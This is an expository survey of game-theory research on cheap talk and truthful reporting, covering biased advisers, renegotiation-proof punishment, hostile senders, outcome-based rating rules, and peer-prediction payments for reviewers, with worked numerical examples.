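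Pavesi and Scotti find that this breakdown depends on the receiver doubting the adviser's motives but not his ability. If she doubts both, wrong advice makes him look incompetent, so an adviser who cares enough about being hired again may report truthfully whether or not he is biased.

If biased and unbiased advisers both tell the truth, the receiver learns nothing about which kind she has. Pavesi and Scotti show that she may prefer biased advisers to lie sometimes, so that she can identify and replace them before a more important decision. In another of their equilibria, a patient plans to leave any doctor who recommends a treatment that a biased doctor would profit from. Unbiased doctors then never recommend that treatment, even to patients who need it.

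### Threats that both sides would rather forget

Suppose the receiver knows the sender's bias, faces a new, unrelated decision in every period, and learns the true state after each one. She can then threaten never to listen again after a lie. With a bias of 0.1, a lie gains the sender at most 0.01 once. He then loses an extra 0.083 in every later period, the difference between his losses under babbling and full honesty, so even a sender who cares little about the future would tell the truth.

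In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) doubt that anyone would carry out this threat. After a lie, both players would be better off returning to honest advice than babbling forever, and nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. A sender who foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore rule out any equilibrium in which one situation the players could reach is worse for both of them than another.

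The receiver must therefore be at least as well off while punishing the sender as she normally is. Otherwise, both would want to call off the punishment. If she normally had perfect information and acted on it in her own interest, she could do as well during a punishment only by continuing to believe the sender and act on his word, so he could lie again. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that if there is some conflict of interest and the receiver's best action is different in each state, she cannot get close to her ideal outcome.

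The receiver can still do well by giving up a little. In the uniform-quadratic case, the sender reports the exact state and she chooses an action somewhat above it. With a bias of 0.1, the conditions for sustaining this imply that she has to add about 0.031, which lowers her payoff by only 0.001 per period. If the sender lies, for a while she adds nothing and takes no action above about 0.86. This punishment lowers her payoff no more than the usual addition does, and even the sender's best lie during it would leave him no better off than usual.

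The receiver can keep her loss to about 0.017 however large the sender's bias, compared with 0.083 if she had no information. These figures assume the players care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

### A hostile sender and a question that never closes

A receiver can punish lies only after finding out about them. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) considers receivers who hear endless messages about a single question and never observe the answer. One such question is whether a vaccine is safe, when some of the public distrust the officials who report on it.

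Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and the sender keeps receiving new evidence that points to the right answer 75 percent of the time. An honest sender reports each piece accurately, and a hostile one reverses it. After thousands of messages, three quarters are "yes". Either the answer is yes and the sender is honest, or the answer is no and the sender is hostile. Further messages can't help the receiver tell which, because both cases produce the same proportion of "yes" messages.

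A receiver who started with even odds on the answer and thought the sender was 90 percent likely to be honest ends up 90 percent sure the answer is yes. Another receiver, with the same starting odds but who put the chance of honesty at 40 percent, ends up thinking the answer is probably no. The two disagree forever, although both reason correctly from the same messages.

A partisan who always wants the answer to be "yes" can have a similar effect by ignoring his evidence and saying "yes" at random three quarters of the time. Cheng and Hsiaw prove that receivers learn the truth in the long run only if no possible type of sender imitates honest reporting in this way or sends pure noise. Letting receivers pay to check the facts doesn't make more types of sender honest, because in equilibrium only some receivers check. Concern for reputation can make more types honest, though it stops some others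 from deceiving without making them report honestly.

### Ratings that depend on later outcomes

If the receiver does observe outcomes and can commit to a decision rule, she can use those outcomes to test the sender's claim. How much the claim affects her later decisions then depends on how well it fits what she has since observed. Boleslavsky and Lewis (2016) studied this approach for an adviser who has an extreme conflict of interest and whose bias the receiver knows. Hao and Duan extend it to a platform with one reviewer, who may want either the highest or the lowest rating.

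In their rule, the platform announces in advance how it will set all its ratings. The reviewer says at the start whether a service is good or bad. The platform then issues a rating in each period, observes how customers fared, and bases later ratings on both the review and those outcomes.

With only one period, the rule has no effect, because the platform has no outcome to base its rating on. As in plain cheap talk, a partisan will choose whichever word brings the rating he prefers. To make him honest, the platform has to give the same rating after either word, which means ignoring the review.

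Two periods are enough to change this. Suppose 30 percent of services are good. Outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 1 for a good service and −1 for a bad one. Hao and Duan's formulas then give these ratings:

| Review | First rating | Second rating after an outcome of 2 | Second rating after an outcome of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.79 | 0.85 | −2.61 |
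| "Bad" | −0.91 | 2.49 | −0.97 |

When an outcome contradicts the review, the second rating moves far toward the outcome. If a partisan praises a bad service, the first rating is 1.70 higher than it would have been after an honest review, but the second is 1.70 lower on average. He gains nothing by lying, and neither does a reviewer who falsely calls a good service bad.

The platform's error is 0.13 per period higher than it would be with full information, and this excess approaches zero as the number of periods grows. The excess would be 0.84 if the platform gave every service the same rating, and about 0.62 if it ignored the review but learned from the first outcome.

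These results depend on ratings far outside the range of plausible quality. A bad service has an outcome of −3 or lower about 2 percent of the time. After a "good" review and an outcome of −3, the second rating is about −25. A site that shows one to five stars could not impose such a penalty. The platform would also be tempted to abandon the rule. Every review is honest in equilibrium, so when a service with a "good" review has a terrible outcome, the platform knows this was bad luck but must still publish a rating it knows to be wrong.

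### Making the sender pay

Payments can also make claims credible. *Relational Communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2019) studies a repeated relationship in which the players can make voluntary payments to each other at any point, and the sender's payments show that his messages are sincere.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the receiver believes the sender only if he pays her 0.2 times the state he claims, measured in the same units as the losses. If he exaggerates slightly, the extra payment cancels his gain from the higher action, so he reports every state exactly. This is costly signalling rather than cheap talk. He would pay 0.1 on average, more than he loses under cheap talk, so he would agree only if he got something in return. In Kolotilin and Li's model, the receiver can compensate the sender with a payment before he learns the state.

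Full honesty is therefore possible even between impatient players. But the receiver is still tempted to use what she learns only for her own benefit. Kolotilin and Li find that, because of this temptation, the sender should sometimes be vague about extreme states if the receiver's preferred action responds more strongly to the state than his does. With a constant bias, their preferred actions respond equally to the state, and full honesty is best.

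Their main example is a lobbyist who gives a politician both information and campaign contributions. Openly paying for a decision would usually be illegal, so the two have to rely on an informal understanding.

### Paying reviewers who agree

A platform could instead pay its reviewers for honesty. If it will never learn whether a review was true, it can only compare it with other reviews. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which pays a reviewer according to how well his report predicts another reviewer's.

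The simplest version pays two reviewers of the same product $1 each when they agree. Suppose products are equally likely to be good or bad and each reviewer's impression is right 80 percent of the time. Two honest reviewers then agree 68 percent of the time. A reviewer who expects the other to be honest therefore earns 68 cents on average by telling the truth and 32 cents by lying.

This fails when most products are good. If 90 percent are, a reviewer with a bad impression should still see a 62 percent chance that the other will say "good", so he earns more by saying "good" himself. Peer prediction avoids this by treating each report as a forecast of the other reviewer's report. A "good" report counts as forecasting a 78 percent chance that the other will say "good", and a "bad" report as forecasting a 62 percent chance. The platform could pay $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. A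 reviewer with a bad impression would then earn an average of about 76 cents by being honest and 73 or 74 cents by lying. To set these payments, the platform needs to know how common good products are and how accurate reviewers are.

People can also agree because they are lazy. If everyone says "good" without looking, they always agree and the simple rule pays the full dollar. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a rule for workers who judge many items and choose how much effort to make. It pays workers for agreeing on the same item, but subtracts the agreement expected from how often each worker gives each answer on other items.

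With even odds and 80 percent accuracy, two honest workers agree on the same item 68 percent of the time and would agree by chance 50 percent of the time, so each earns 18 cents per item on average. Workers who always say "good" agree every time, but their rate of agreement by chance is also 100 percent, so they earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays workers more.

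### How large a bribe defeats the payment?

The workers in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model care only about pay and effort, whereas a partisan also cares about the result. In the example, each lie reduces a worker's expected pay by 36 cents for every dollar the platform offers for agreement, so a worker who gains more than that from a false "good" will lie.

To outbid the $10 that some Amazon sellers pay on top of a refund, a platform would have to offer about $28 for agreement. It would then pay honest reviewers an average of $5 per review, even for products whose sellers never bribed anyone. These figures leave out the value of the free product, which would raise them further.

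The payment also works less well when there are more partisans. If 40 percent of the other reviewers say "good" whatever the quality, a lie costs only about 22 cents per dollar offered, so the platform would have to offer about $46 to outbid the same $10.

Uninformative equilibria remain because the platform compares reports only with each other, not with the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh cite evidence that in some earlier schemes, always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" were both equilibria, and at least one of them paid more than honesty. Under their own rule, these equilibria no longer pay more than honesty. But, as with babbling, a single worker still gains nothing by being honest if everyone else says "good" regardless of quality.

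Full effort and honest reporting is essentially the only equilibrium if each item has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted worker who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. This holds even if the platform doesn't know who the trusted workers are. But when workers have a stake in the result, a small chance may not be enough, because the expected reward for honesty may be smaller than the gain from lying.
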